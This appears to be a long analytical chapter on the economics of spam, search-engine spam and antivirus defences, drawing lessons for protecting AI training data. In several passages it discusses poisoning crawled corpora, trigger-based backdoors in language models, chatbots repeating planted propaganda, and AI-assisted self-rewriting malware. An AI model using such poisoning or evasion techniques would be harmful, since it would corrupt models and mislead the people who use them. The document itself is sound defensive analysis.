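If each sale depends on a chain of services, defenders can look for the service that is hardest to replace. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), followed the whole chain for pharmaceuticals, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly 969 million web addresses from spam, visited enough of them to cover 98% of the total, and traced the shops to 45 affiliate programmes and brands. They also attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of them, and the transaction records showed which bank had collected each payment for the seller.

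| Service | Largest suppliers' share | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar sold almost 40% | About 900 registrars; under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of companies; hijacked computers from $5 per thousand |
| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% | Few willing banks; days or weeks to open an account |

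The shares are weighted by how much spam advertised each shop. The figure for banks is also based on the assumption that all shops in a programme used the same bank. The test purchases confirmed this, with two exceptions.

Acting against the largest registrar would hurt sellers much less than acting against their banks, because a seller who loses a domain name can buy another within minutes. Online pharmacies are high-risk customers, so banks commonly hold back 10% of the pharmacies' revenue for three to six months in case buyers demand refunds. A seller whose account closes can lose that money and miss sales while looking for a new bank.

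Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study and found only one bank they had not already seen. They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks known to serve spammers. A few test purchases would keep the list of these banks up to date, and defenders could add a bank faster than sellers could find another. Spam filters had rarely been able to adapt faster than spammers.

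### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. Brand owners could buy from a shop, use the transaction to identify its bank and complain to the card network, which then put pressure on the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by buying from 40 programmes over two years. They attempted 676 orders, and 429 succeeded.

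In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint. What mattered more was whether the seller could carry on without it. McCoy and colleagues compared accounts that had drawn complaints with others that sellers had stopped using:

| Later purchases from the same programme | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
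| Went through another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| None succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but most found another one. Sellers whose accounts drew complaints were hardly more likely to stop selling than those whose accounts drew none. A forced move was still expensive, because the old bank could hold back more than $1 million, while the test purchase that started the process cost a few tens of dollars.

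The overall figures combine two trades with very different results. Purchases stopped succeeding after 6 of 16 complaints about software sellers, but after only 4 of 32 about pharmacies. These numbers are small, but events in the software trade support them. From November 2011, one large software manufacturer complained about every programme selling counterfeits and pursued each new account a seller opened, so banks had no reason to take these sellers on. Within weeks, participants in Russian-language forums reported that the software programmes had closed. Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough, and that trade was larger and more profitable.

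Sellers also tried to keep investigators from buying anything. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for a copy of an identity document or a prescription. These checks deterred real customers too. After one programme began demanding photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programmes accepted only existing customers, although repeat orders had made up only about 30% of sales at the pharmacies for which McCoy had earlier data.

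Other sellers exploited the rules on complaints. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, so two software programmes stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products and kept their banks. Pharmacies began replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent, though customers might not recognise the name. Many also disguised their business. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for drug sales, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery. One software seller took payments through a car-rental agency in Spain. Anyone could complain about these disguises, and banks often closed the accounts as soon as they learned of them.

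Some sellers turned to bank transfers, Western Union or bitcoin, but they had little success because buyers were used to paying by card. At one large online pharmacy, card payments had made up over 95% of revenue.

The measurements end in mid-2012, less than a year after the campaign against software sellers began, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted. In June of that year, Krebs on Security's *PharmaLeaks* (2012) reported Symantec figures showing that spam's share of email had recently reached a historic low but had been rising since April. By then several big pharmacy programmes had shrunk or closed, and rivals were competing for their customers. This evidence suggests that closing accounts kept working only while someone watched for new ones, which a determined company could afford to do.

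### Attempts to put a price on email

A more direct way to make spam unprofitable would be to charge postage on every email. Storm's pharmacy emails would have brought in less than a thousandth of a cent each, so postage of a thousandth of a cent would have exceeded the campaign's entire revenue. At that rate, someone who sends 10,000 emails a year would pay ten cents.

The charge would be hard to collect. Spammers would not volunteer to pay, and email has no means of payment, as Hern points out. Receivers cannot refuse unpaid mail until nearly all senders pay, and senders have little reason to pay until receivers insist. Lecture notes from MIT's *The economics of spam* raise the same problem of getting everyone to switch at once. They add that spammers might avoid the charge by using hijacked computers, presumably at the owners' expense, but that the charge might still greatly reduce spam.

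Proof-of-work stamps were meant to require computing time from senders instead of money. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992, and Adam Back's Hashcash put a version into practice in 1997. The sender's computer solves a small puzzle for each message, and the receiver can check the answer almost instantly. The delay hardly matters to someone who writes a few emails a day.

Suppose a stamp takes ten seconds to compute (an invented figure). One computer could then send at most 8,640 emails a day. Each active bot in Cutwail's fastest operation sent about 342,000, so stamps would cut that botnet's output by about 97%. However, a charity with a million subscribers would need 116 days of computing on one machine to send a single newsletter, and it would have to pay for that computing, while the botnet's operator uses other people's machines and electricity. A stamp slow enough to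 compute that it hurt spammers would therefore hurt honest bulk senders more, unless receivers exempted them. Deciding whom to exempt requires the kind of reputation system that filters already use.

Proof-of-work postage never spread widely. Google and Yahoo succeeded in requiring bulk senders to authenticate their email in 2024, but authentication adds almost nothing to the cost of sending each legitimate message.

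Others proposed wasting the sellers' time. Randall Lewis, a colleague of Rao and Reiley, suggested placing fake orders with shops that advertise through spam, although some honest shops would inevitably receive them too. Gans suggested a similar idea to Yahoo and Google and was told it would count as an attack under American law.

### Who has an account to close?

Pressure on payments worked against people who needed many small sums from strangers and had only one convenient way to collect them. Buyers would not go to much trouble for cheap pills, so losing card payments could ruin a shop. Such pressure works less well when the victim has a strong reason to pay. A company whose files a criminal has locked may be willing to buy cryptocurrency, and no bank can then close the criminal's account.

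Blocking payments does not work on attackers whose reward is something other than a payment. Storm's postcard emails were meant to infect new computers, not to sell anything. Someone who poisons training data to sabotage a model also has no customer payments to block, although a higher cost per attempt would still limit how much they can do on a fixed budget. Blocking payments could still work against a fraudster who wants chatbots to recommend a fake pharmacy, because the pharmacy has to take payment from its customers.

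## Why has web spam lasted through decades of search engine countermeasures?

Sellers of pills and counterfeits could wait for customers to search for their goods instead of sending email. Wang, Savage and Voelker note in *Juice* (2013) that the most successful advertiser in one study of online pharmacies specialized in search rankings. Ferrara dates search engine spam from 1998, the year Google was founded. Search engines have stayed useful since then, but they have never eliminated spam. They judge a page partly by its reputation, and spammers keep finding ways to fake, buy or steal one. Penalties also tend to arrive after the spammer has made some money.

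### How links became votes

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so a site could climb by repeating popular search terms, sometimes in text the same colour as the background. PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, uses links instead. Imagine a reader who follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it. If the web has *N* pages, then

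PageRank = 0.15/*N* + 0.85 × (the shares received from pages that link to it)

Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. Suppose the whole web is three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A:

| Page | Receives | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| A | All of C's score | 0.388 |
| B | Half of A's score | 0.215 |
| C | Half of A's score and all of B's | 0.397 |

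A and B each have one incoming link, but A's score is nearly twice B's because its link comes from the top page, which links to nothing else.

Authors control the words on their own pages but not what other people link to, so PageRank was harder to manipulate than word counts. Its weakness is the 0.15/*N* that every page gets just for existing. Link farms pool these small scores. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the most effective layout, in which every supporting page links only to the target and the target links back. With *k* supporting pages and no links from outside, the target's score is

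(0.85*k* + 1) / 1.85*N*

A farm of 1,000 pages gives its target a score about 460 times that of an average page. The main limit on a farm's size is the cost of domains, hosting and labour.

Links from established sites are worth much more than links from farm pages. By the same calculation, one link from a page that has 1,000 times the average score and ten outgoing links is worth as much as 667 farm pages. So spammers also tried to get their links into web directories and unmoderated message boards.

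### Spreading trust from vetted sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed limiting the imaginary reader's random jumps to sites that a person has checked. Farm pages then start with no score to pool, and trust reaches other sites only through links from the vetted ones. Trust shrinks by 15% at each step and is split evenly among a page's links, so a vetted site with ten links passes 8.5% of its score to each. The method relies on good sites seldom linking to spam.

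The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites indexed by the AltaVista search engine. They examined 1,250 candidates for their vetted set and kept 178. Each had to be run by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company, because they expected such sites to stay trustworthy for longer. They sampled sites from 20 tiers of the ranking. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from the second tier, roughly 87th to 751st place, were spam. The top five tiers under TrustRank contained virtually none. The test was not fully independent, because one of the researchers judged all the sites, after watching a search company's experts at work.

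Checking 1,250 sites to help rank 31 million took very little work. However, more than 13 million of those sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave each of them a score of zero unless it was in the vetted set. An honest new site with no links therefore got the same score as a new spam site with none. PageRank could not separate them either, but a search engine can tolerate this because few people would see those sites anyway.

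Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that spammers could also trick good sites into linking to spam. A spammer could post links on a message board, much as a poisoner might use reader comments to get text into a training corpus. A spammer could also set up a "honey pot", such as a useful copy of some software documentation with hidden links to spam, and wait for honest people to link to it.

Spammers can also take over a trusted site. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it, and the old links still point to it. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) gives the example of a medical site's former domain reused for casino pages. (Buyers of expired domains can similarly change the contents of some image datasets.) Hackers can add pages to a site without its owner noticing, and some reputable sites rent out space. TrustRank cannot detect any of this from links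 alone, because people made the links in good faith.

### A botnet made of hacked websites

In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker describe GR, a botnet that averaged 695 hacked websites at a time. A program on each site showed Google's crawler a page full of currently popular search terms and links to other hacked sites, but sent people who arrived from Google to a scam, usually a fake antivirus program. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the original page. Showing a crawler different content from what people see is called cloaking.

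GR's operator could get pages into the results for a popular search within 24 hours, while Google took more than 48 hours to start countering them. For ten days in April 2011, this botnet produced 58% of the cloaked results that the researchers found for trending searches. *deSEO*, by John, Yu and colleagues, describes another attack that used more than 5,000 domains and attracted over 81,000 visits.

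Website owners reacted much more slowly than Google. More than half of the sites that eventually stopped running the program had been infected for over two months, and 549 of the 1,497 sites seen in the botnet were still infected at the end of the study. Wang, Savage and Voelker contacted nearly 70 owners, and only seven removed the program. But hacked sites were profitable for a much shorter time than they were infected. Most of the sites that sent searchers to scams did so for less than a week, which suggests that Google's countermeasures had some effect.

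The operator also kept improving the software. The program rephrased copied text to avoid duplicate detection, and one version also altered images, for example by inverting their colours. Developers of training corpora face the same problem, because deleting exact copies does not remove thousands of reworded versions of the same text.

The GR botnet declined when it lost its main source of income. After the FBI acted against the fake antivirus trade in June 2011, the number of search results leading to the botnet's scams fell to almost nothing. The operator tried pirated software, malicious downloads and paid clicks, but never returned to the earlier level of activity. The hacked sites were still available, so the operator probably had nothing equally profitable to advertise. Sellers of counterfeit software suffered a similar decline when banks closed their accounts.

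### Counterfeit handbags and seized domains

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied sellers of counterfeit luxury goods, who faced opposition from both Google and the brands. For eight months from November 2013, the researchers ran daily Google searches for 16 groups of products, using 100 search terms for each. They found 2.7 million results that led to 7,484 counterfeit shops. In the five worst-affected groups, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were spam at some point.

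Google could move a page down the rankings or label it as possibly hacked. The brands went to court to seize the shops' domains, usually through specialist firms. Two of these firms, Greer, Burns & Crain and SMGPA, seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, including those of 290 shops in the study.

| | Google's "hacked" label | GBC's seizures | SMGPA's seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 13–32 days | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
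| Reach | 2.5% of spam results | 214 shops | 76 shops |
| Shops replaced by the seller | Not measured | 130 | 57 |
| Average time to replace them | Not measured | 7 days | 15 days |

The delays are ranges because the researchers could not always tell exactly when a label or seizure took effect. Even by the lowest estimates, a shop had about seven weeks to trade before it lost its domain, and most sellers then replaced the domain within about two weeks. Some switched before the seizure, including a counterfeit Chanel shop that had already moved its visitors to a second domain.

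The legal process to seize a domain could also cost 50 to 100 times as much as the few dollars a spammer paid for a new one. Brands reduced the cost per domain by seizing hundreds at once, but such large cases took longer to prepare. A counterfeit handbag that cost about $20 to make sold for $250, so one sale could pay for dozens of new domains.

The researchers measured the effect on sales by placing test orders and comparing the order numbers, as others had done with spam-advertised pharmacies. Orders at a British shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes fell as soon as its domain was seized in February 2014. Orders at the seller's other shops continued as before, and within 24 hours the seller was sending visitors to a new domain.

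Losing search positions may have done more harm. In December 2013 most of one large campaign's pages disappeared from the top 100 results. Orders at its shops slowed, and the shops later stopped processing purchases. Wang, Der and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the sellers had stopped promoting them. Moving spam off the first page of results is not always enough to stop orders. In March 2014 another campaign had almost no pages in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high.

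Search visitors were also good customers. The Chanel shop received about one order for every 151 visits, compared with one attempted purchase for every 376 visits at the imitation pharmacy advertised by the Storm botnet. The Chanel shop's true sales rate is probably lower, because it numbered orders before customers paid. Still, people who search for a product already want it, so each visit is worth more to a spammer.

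### Borrowed reputations and machine-written pages

Google announced three new spam policies in March 2024. The first covers expired domains bought mainly for their rankings. The second covers "scaled content abuse", which is producing many pages of little value to manipulate rankings. It applies whether people or software wrote the pages, because Google could no longer always tell which had. The third covers "site reputation abuse", in which a site publishes someone else's pages mainly so that those pages benefit from the site's ranking.

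Reputation abuse works because Google, according to its current policies, generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. Without some such presumption, every new article in a respected newspaper would start with no reputation. One example of abuse in the policies is a medical site that hosts a third party's page about the "best casinos". Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns site owners that moving such pages to another established site may break the rule again, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to.

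This rule is hard to enforce because honest publishers also earn money from coupons, sponsored articles and product links. Google uses human reviewers to judge whether the host site really controls the content. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the policy treated publishers unfairly. Under its current rules, Google no longer applies manual penalties for reputation abuse to results shown in the European Economic Area. Google may instead rank the offending pages in those results separately from the rest of the site, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages. The pages then lose the benefit of the host site's reputation without being removed, and a mistake does less harm to an honest publisher.

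It is hard to say whether search results have improved overall. Google said in April 2024 that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but did not publish the data behind this figure. Researchers in Germany had followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They found that most results contained affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Changes to the ranking systems often helped only briefly. The study covered one of the most commercial kinds of search, so results for other kinds may be better.

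AI has made it much cheaper to fill a website. The marketing company Graphite ran AI-detection software on English-language articles from Common Crawl's archives and estimated that AI had written about half of those published in late 2024. In a separate sample of articles that ranked in Google's results, the estimated share was only 14%. The detector makes mistakes, and many AI-written articles are not spam. But the difference suggests that search ranking filters out a lot of the material that crawlers collect. A developer who trains on a crawl doesn't get the benefit of that ranking.

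### Steering the answers of AI search

Chatbots and search engines that answer questions directly have given spammers a new target. By November 2026, Google's definition of spam included attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. Marketers openly sell a legitimate version, often called answer engine optimisation. A media researcher told AdNews that whether people call such work poisoning or a brand campaign may depend on their perspective.

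DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated a false report from posts on the discussion site Reddit that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One post said that Vice President JD Vance was 205 years old and had infected Trump by biting him. The posters belonged to a group that had gained 46,000 followers since January 2026. They exploited the same weakness as message-board spammers, by putting their text on a site that search engines value for other people's contributions. This was probably a case of live-lookup manipulation, and there is no evidence that it also affected any model's training.

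Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts clearly satirical. A spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. Even if Reddit removes a post quickly, a crawler may already have saved it.

In a larger effort, the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people read them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Seven of the chatbots cited the network's articles, which shows that they were searching the web in those cases. The test could not show whether the articles had also affected training.

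Academic researchers later asked four chatbots about similar subjects and found false claims in only about 5% of answers. They thought the chatbots mainly cited Pravda sites when there was little reliable material on a question. NewsGuard's higher figure is not surprising, because it tested claims that the network was known to have spread. Both results suggest that planted pages have the most influence on obscure subjects, where they have less competition.

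### From search index to training corpus

Web spam is the closest precedent for poisoned training data, because search engines and AI developers both have to choose among crawled pages that strangers wrote. Cloaking works against both because a site can recognise an AI company's crawler as easily as Google's. The tools that opponents of AI use to feed junk to crawlers already rely on this.

Many training corpora also inherit a link-based ranking. Common Crawl cannot save the whole web, so it uses links between sites to help decide which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. Its main measure is harmonic centrality. Every other site adds to a site's score 1 divided by the number of links in the shortest chain between them, so a site that links directly adds 1 and a site two links away adds 1/2.

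A link farm can raise this score too, but a link from a popular site again raises it much more. Suppose 1,000 sites link to a popular site, which then links to a new one. The new site gains 1 point from the popular site and up to 500 from the 1,000 sites behind it. A farm would need 501 separate domains linking directly to the new site to match that. Spammers therefore have the same reasons to buy an expired domain or hack an established site as they do with Google.

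But a high score matters less in a training corpus. A search spammer has to outrank competitors because few people look beyond the first results. A poisoner only needs the page to enter the crawl and pass the later filters, after which it usually counts as much as any other page of the same length. Defences that protect searchers by pushing spam down the rankings therefore don't protect a model that learns from everything in the corpus.

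Late penalties also protect AI training data less well than they protect searchers. Google can drop a hacked page from its results two days after it appears, and searchers are safe from then on. Common Crawl's archive keeps the version it crawled, and developers may train on that copy years later. They can apply an up-to-date blocklist to an old crawl, but blocking every site that was ever hacked would also remove the legitimate pages that earned those sites their reputation.

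## Did antivirus software ever get ahead of malware?

Antivirus companies seldom got ahead by recognising malicious files, because attackers could alter a file faster than anyone could analyse it. Defenders did better when they judged a file by where it came from, and better still when they closed a route that malware used to spread. Attackers responded by tricking people into running malware themselves. Those who attacked only a few valuable targets could still go unnoticed for months.

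### How repacking defeats signatures

The simplest signature is a hash, a short code computed from a file's whole content, so changing a single character produces a different hash. Antivirus companies also use signatures that match only a distinctive stretch of code, which still work after small edits. Attackers defeat both kinds with packers, programs that compress or encrypt the malware and add a short routine to restore it when it runs. Each copy looks different on disk but does the same thing.

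In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues tracked how often distributors repacked malware, which changes the file but not what the program does. They studied services that charge criminals to put malware on other people's computers, and collected more than a million files from four of them between August 2010 and February 2011. In August 2010, distributors repacked the average malware family (a group of closely related programs) every 11 days. They repacked the ten most common families every 6.5 days on average, and a fake antivirus program called Securitysuite more than twice a day. One service repacked its own software on request. When the researchers asked for it 27 times in a row, they received 27 different working files.

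Microsoft reported in 2017 that about 96% of the malware files its antivirus software blocked had appeared on only one computer, so a signature for one exact file is of little use to anyone else. The installation services also checked that antivirus products missed their files before sending them out. They told customers to avoid free online scanners, which often pass samples to antivirus companies.

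Attackers changed how their programs behaved much less often than they changed the files themselves. Caballero and colleagues wrote signatures for the network traffic that each malware family produced, such as its messages to its operator. Signatures based on the August files matched 92% of that month's downloads, 86% of September's and 77% of October's. These signatures only had to sort malware into families, which is easier than distinguishing malware from legitimate software. Still, they kept working well, as did SpamAssassin's rules about the software spammers used to send mail.

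### Why no detector can be perfect

Could a clever enough program recognise every virus, however its author disguised it? The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that it could not. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
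2. Someone can then write a program, P, that contains a copy of D and runs it on P itself.
3. The author makes P infect other programs if D answers "not a virus", and do nothing if D answers "virus".
4. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs, so D is wrong again.

Either way, D is wrong about P, so D cannot be perfect. The blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) covers this result and a second classic one, which shows that some viruses change too much as they spread for any error-free detector to recognise all their forms.

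The proof shows that every detector makes at least one mistake, but not that mistakes are common among the programs people encounter. A defender can also avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a company that lets its computers run only approved programs will block every unapproved virus, along with plenty of harmless software. Cohen turned to detection because prevention seemed infeasible if people wanted to share programs widely, so restricting what programs can share remains an option.

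Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results and list behaviour that depends on a trigger among the things no program can always detect. A backdoor in a language model also depends on a trigger, but the proofs do not carry over exactly, because a model that accepts inputs of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs. A tester could in principle try them all, though in practice there are far too many.

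### Detectors that learn, and how they age

Antivirus companies also train detectors on examples of harmful and harmless software. These detectors look for features that many malicious programs share, so they can catch files nobody has seen before. Researchers had published almost perfect results for some of these detectors, but Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues suspected that the tests were too easy. In *TESSERACT* (2018), they repeated the tests for two well-known Android detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016.

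Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed, 90% of apps malicious | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Dates mixed, 10% of apps malicious | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malicious | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Testing a detector on too much malware makes it look better than it is, because the test includes few harmless apps that it could flag by mistake. A detector that flags every app gets an F1 score of 0.95 when 90% of the apps are malicious, but only 0.18 when 10% are, which is closer to the true share on Android.

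Mixing the dates distorts test results more. When researchers randomly split apps into training and test sets, the training set will probably contain examples of nearly every malware family in the test set, including families that appeared later than most of the training apps. A detector in real use has no examples of families that haven't appeared yet. Some researchers also took their harmless and malicious apps from different periods, which lets a detector tell them apart by date, as one spam filter did.

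In the realistic test, about three-quarters of each detector's alarms were correct. The low scores came mainly from missed malware. Over the two years, DREBIN caught an average of 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid caught 20%. Few malware writers were probably trying to evade these two academic detectors, so most of the decline probably reflects ordinary changes in software. Attackers who studied a detector could presumably make it fail sooner.

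Retraining helps, but someone has to label the new examples. Labelling every new app and adding it to the training data each month raised DREBIN's average score from 0.58 to 0.82. That took 71,988 labels, or about 900 days' work at 80 apps a day, a rate that Pendlebury and colleagues cite as an estimate of an average company's capacity. When they labelled only the 1% of apps that DREBIN was least sure about, 709 labels, or about nine days' work, raised the score to 0.71, more than half of the full improvement.

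MaMaDroid reached only 0.68 even with every label. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that retrained detectors may still perform inconsistently over time. Retraining also exposes a detector to poisoning.

### Closing the routes that malware used

A worm can spread by connecting to a computer over the internet and exploiting a fault in its software. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall in almost all configurations. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) explains that the firewall protects against such worms by blocking incoming traffic the computer has not requested. Rewriting the worm's code does not get it past the firewall, because the firewall does not inspect the code.

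Microsoft later compared Windows versions using a free tool that removes common malware. *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (Keizer, 2006) reports that, after adjusting for how often the tool ran on each version, Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of removals and the two earlier releases of XP for 63%. The firewall cannot explain the whole difference, because Service Pack 2 also fixed many other faults, and a Microsoft manager acknowledged that its users were more likely to install updates automatically and perhaps less likely to take risks.

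The end of AutoRun is better evidence. This Windows feature could start a program automatically when someone plugged in a USB drive, and malware used it to spread between computers. An update in February 2011 switched it off for USB drives on older versions of Windows. Microsoft (2011) reported that by May, infections per scanned computer had fallen 59% on XP and 74% on Vista compared with 2010.

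Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reports that infection rates hardly changed on Windows 7, which already restricted AutoRun, or on XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft no longer supported. If AutoRun malware had been declining for some other reason, infections should have fallen on those systems too.

Attackers still had other routes. In the first half of 2011, 43% of the malware detected by Microsoft's removal tool used AutoRun and almost 45% needed the user to do something, such as open a file, according to Microsoft figures summarised in gHacks' *Windows XP Has 10-Times The Infection Rate Of Windows 7*. Email attacks had already shifted away from worms. Rains's *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* records that worms fell from 95% of the malware detected in email in early 2006 to 49% later that year. Phishing messages and emails with malicious web frames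 rose from 27% to 37% between late 2006 and early 2007. These are shares of detections, so they do not show whether total malware fell.

The third route was macros, small programs inside Microsoft Office documents. Criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to enable them. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet, and introduced the changes during 2022. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Many attackers evidently moved away from macros before the block fully took effect.

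Attackers moved mainly to container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, and to Windows shortcuts. The number of campaigns using these rose by nearly 175% over the same months. Windows marks a downloaded file as coming from the internet, and Office uses that mark to decide what to block. When someone opened a container, the document inside often had no mark. Attackers could also avoid macros by putting a different kind of malicious program in the container.

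Attackers' use of macros did not recover. IBM's security researchers found 93% less spam carrying documents with the main type of macro in 2023 than in 2022. No single technique replaced macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals testing one method after another. When a method worked, others copied it within weeks or months. Blocking macros remained effective against macro attacks and forced attackers to keep experimenting. The figures count campaigns and emails, so they do not measure how many infections the blocking prevented.

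An AI developer could similarly block one route for poisoning by removing reader comments from every page it collects. This would keep out any text an attacker planted in comments, however it was worded, but the attacker could still publish their own page.

### Judging a file by its reputation

Google built a system called CAMP into its Chrome browser to judge downloads without examining their content. *CAMP*, a paper by Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, evaluates the system's performance from February to July 2012, when it protected about 200 million users. Chrome first checked each download on the user's computer against a list of known malicious addresses and a list of trusted websites and software publishers. These checks settled about 70% of cases.

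For the rest, Chrome sent Google details such as the file's hash, its web address, the server's IP address and any digital signature from its publisher. Google's server looked up how often each of these had appeared with malware. If 6 of the last 10 downloads from an IP address were malicious, for instance, that counted against the next one. The server also flagged a file as "unknown" if Google had never analysed it, no trusted publisher had signed it, and few people had downloaded it or anything else from the same site. Chrome then warned the user.

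In June 2012, CAMP caught about 70% of the files that Google's own analysis identified as malware. Its false positive rate was usually around 1%. It handled 8 to 10 million requests a day, mostly for harmless files, so that rate implies somewhat under 100,000 wrong warnings daily, though some of those files may have been malware that Google's analysis had missed.

Rajab and colleagues also tested four antivirus products on about 8,400 files that CAMP had flagged the same day. The best product detected 25% of them, and all four together detected less than 40%. The comparison favours CAMP, because it included only files that CAMP had caught and the products could not use their makers' online data. But no product flagged more than 83 of 10,000 files that CAMP had passed, so CAMP missed little that these products could detect.

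One campaign shows why reputation was harder to evade than signatures. For about two weeks in early 2012, criminals distributed a fake antivirus program through more than 13,000 web addresses, half of which lasted less than seven minutes. They changed the file roughly every ten minutes, producing over 41,000 versions. Only one of 40 antivirus products recognised a sample, but CAMP warned users from the start because the files were unknown. The constant changes that defeated signatures also kept the files from earning any reputation. The criminals used only five IP addresses, probably because few defenders blocked malware by IP address.

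Reputation systems put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, as TrustRank did with new websites, because a small developer's first program is unknown. Code signing can help. The developer signs the program with a certificate from a recognised authority, so that a computer can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it. Most of the malware that Chrome users tried to download was unsigned, so a trusted signature was good evidence that a file was harmless. Rajab and colleagues estimated that a list of 1,000 trusted signers would cover about 85% of downloads, compared with 73% for 1,000 trusted websites. However, a small developer's first program may be unsigned, and attackers can steal a certificate, as the makers of the Stuxnet worm did.

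App stores go further by making one company responsible for checking software before people install it. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge found in *How Did That Get In My Phone?* that Google's official store supplied 87% of the Android app installations they studied, but 67% of the unwanted ones. Its apps were safer than average, but the store was so large that most unwanted apps still came through it.

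### The attacks that few people saw

All these defences work best against attackers who need many victims. A campaign that reaches thousands of computers gives defenders thousands of chances to notice it. An attacker who wants to break into one company's computers can use a program that has never appeared anywhere else, and may know of a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that is not yet publicly known.

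Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured how long attackers exploited such faults. They took malicious files that antivirus companies had linked to known vulnerabilities and searched records from 11 million computers for earlier appearances of the same files. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days and a median of about eight months.

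Most of these attacks reached only a few of the computers in the study. After disclosure, the number of attacks using each vulnerability grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 as other criminals began using it. The study could detect only vulnerabilities that eventually became public, so its results exclude any that attackers kept secret.

The two kinds of attack also cost very different amounts. The installation services charged between $100 and $180 to infect a thousand computers in the most sought-after countries, or less than 20 cents each. An exploit for an unknown flaw in Windows or a major browser could cost more than $100,000. An attacker will pay that only if a success (*V*) is worth a great deal, but such an attacker is hard to deter by raising the cost of each attempt. Defenders of training data may face both kinds, since flooding the web with junk resembles mass malware, while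 a backdoor aimed at one important model is closer to a targeted intrusion.

### Malware in 2025 and 2026

Antivirus software now detects common malware well. Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives regularly report that leading products block more than 98% of the attacks in their tests. Those products can look up a file's reputation online, which the four products in Google's 2012 comparison could not. Microsoft (2025) said it was blocking about 4.5 million new malware attempts a day. Neither figure measures how often a careful attacker with a single target succeeds.

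Many attackers no longer try to get a suspicious file past antivirus software. In a method called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or CAPTCHA and tells the visitor to paste a command into their computer. SC Media, summarising Microsoft's 2025 findings, reports that ClickFix had become the most common way for attackers to gain access. It also reports that 54% of recipients clicked on phishing emails written with AI, compared with 12% for ordinary ones.

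AI can rewrite both emails and malware. In November 2025 Google described PromptFlux, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Google had seen no evidence that PromptFlux could yet break into a computer. Packers were already producing a new file for every request in 2010, so attackers gain little from using AI to give each copy a different hash. AI would help them more if it could easily change how malware behaves, because behaviour has been a more lasting sign of malware than file content.

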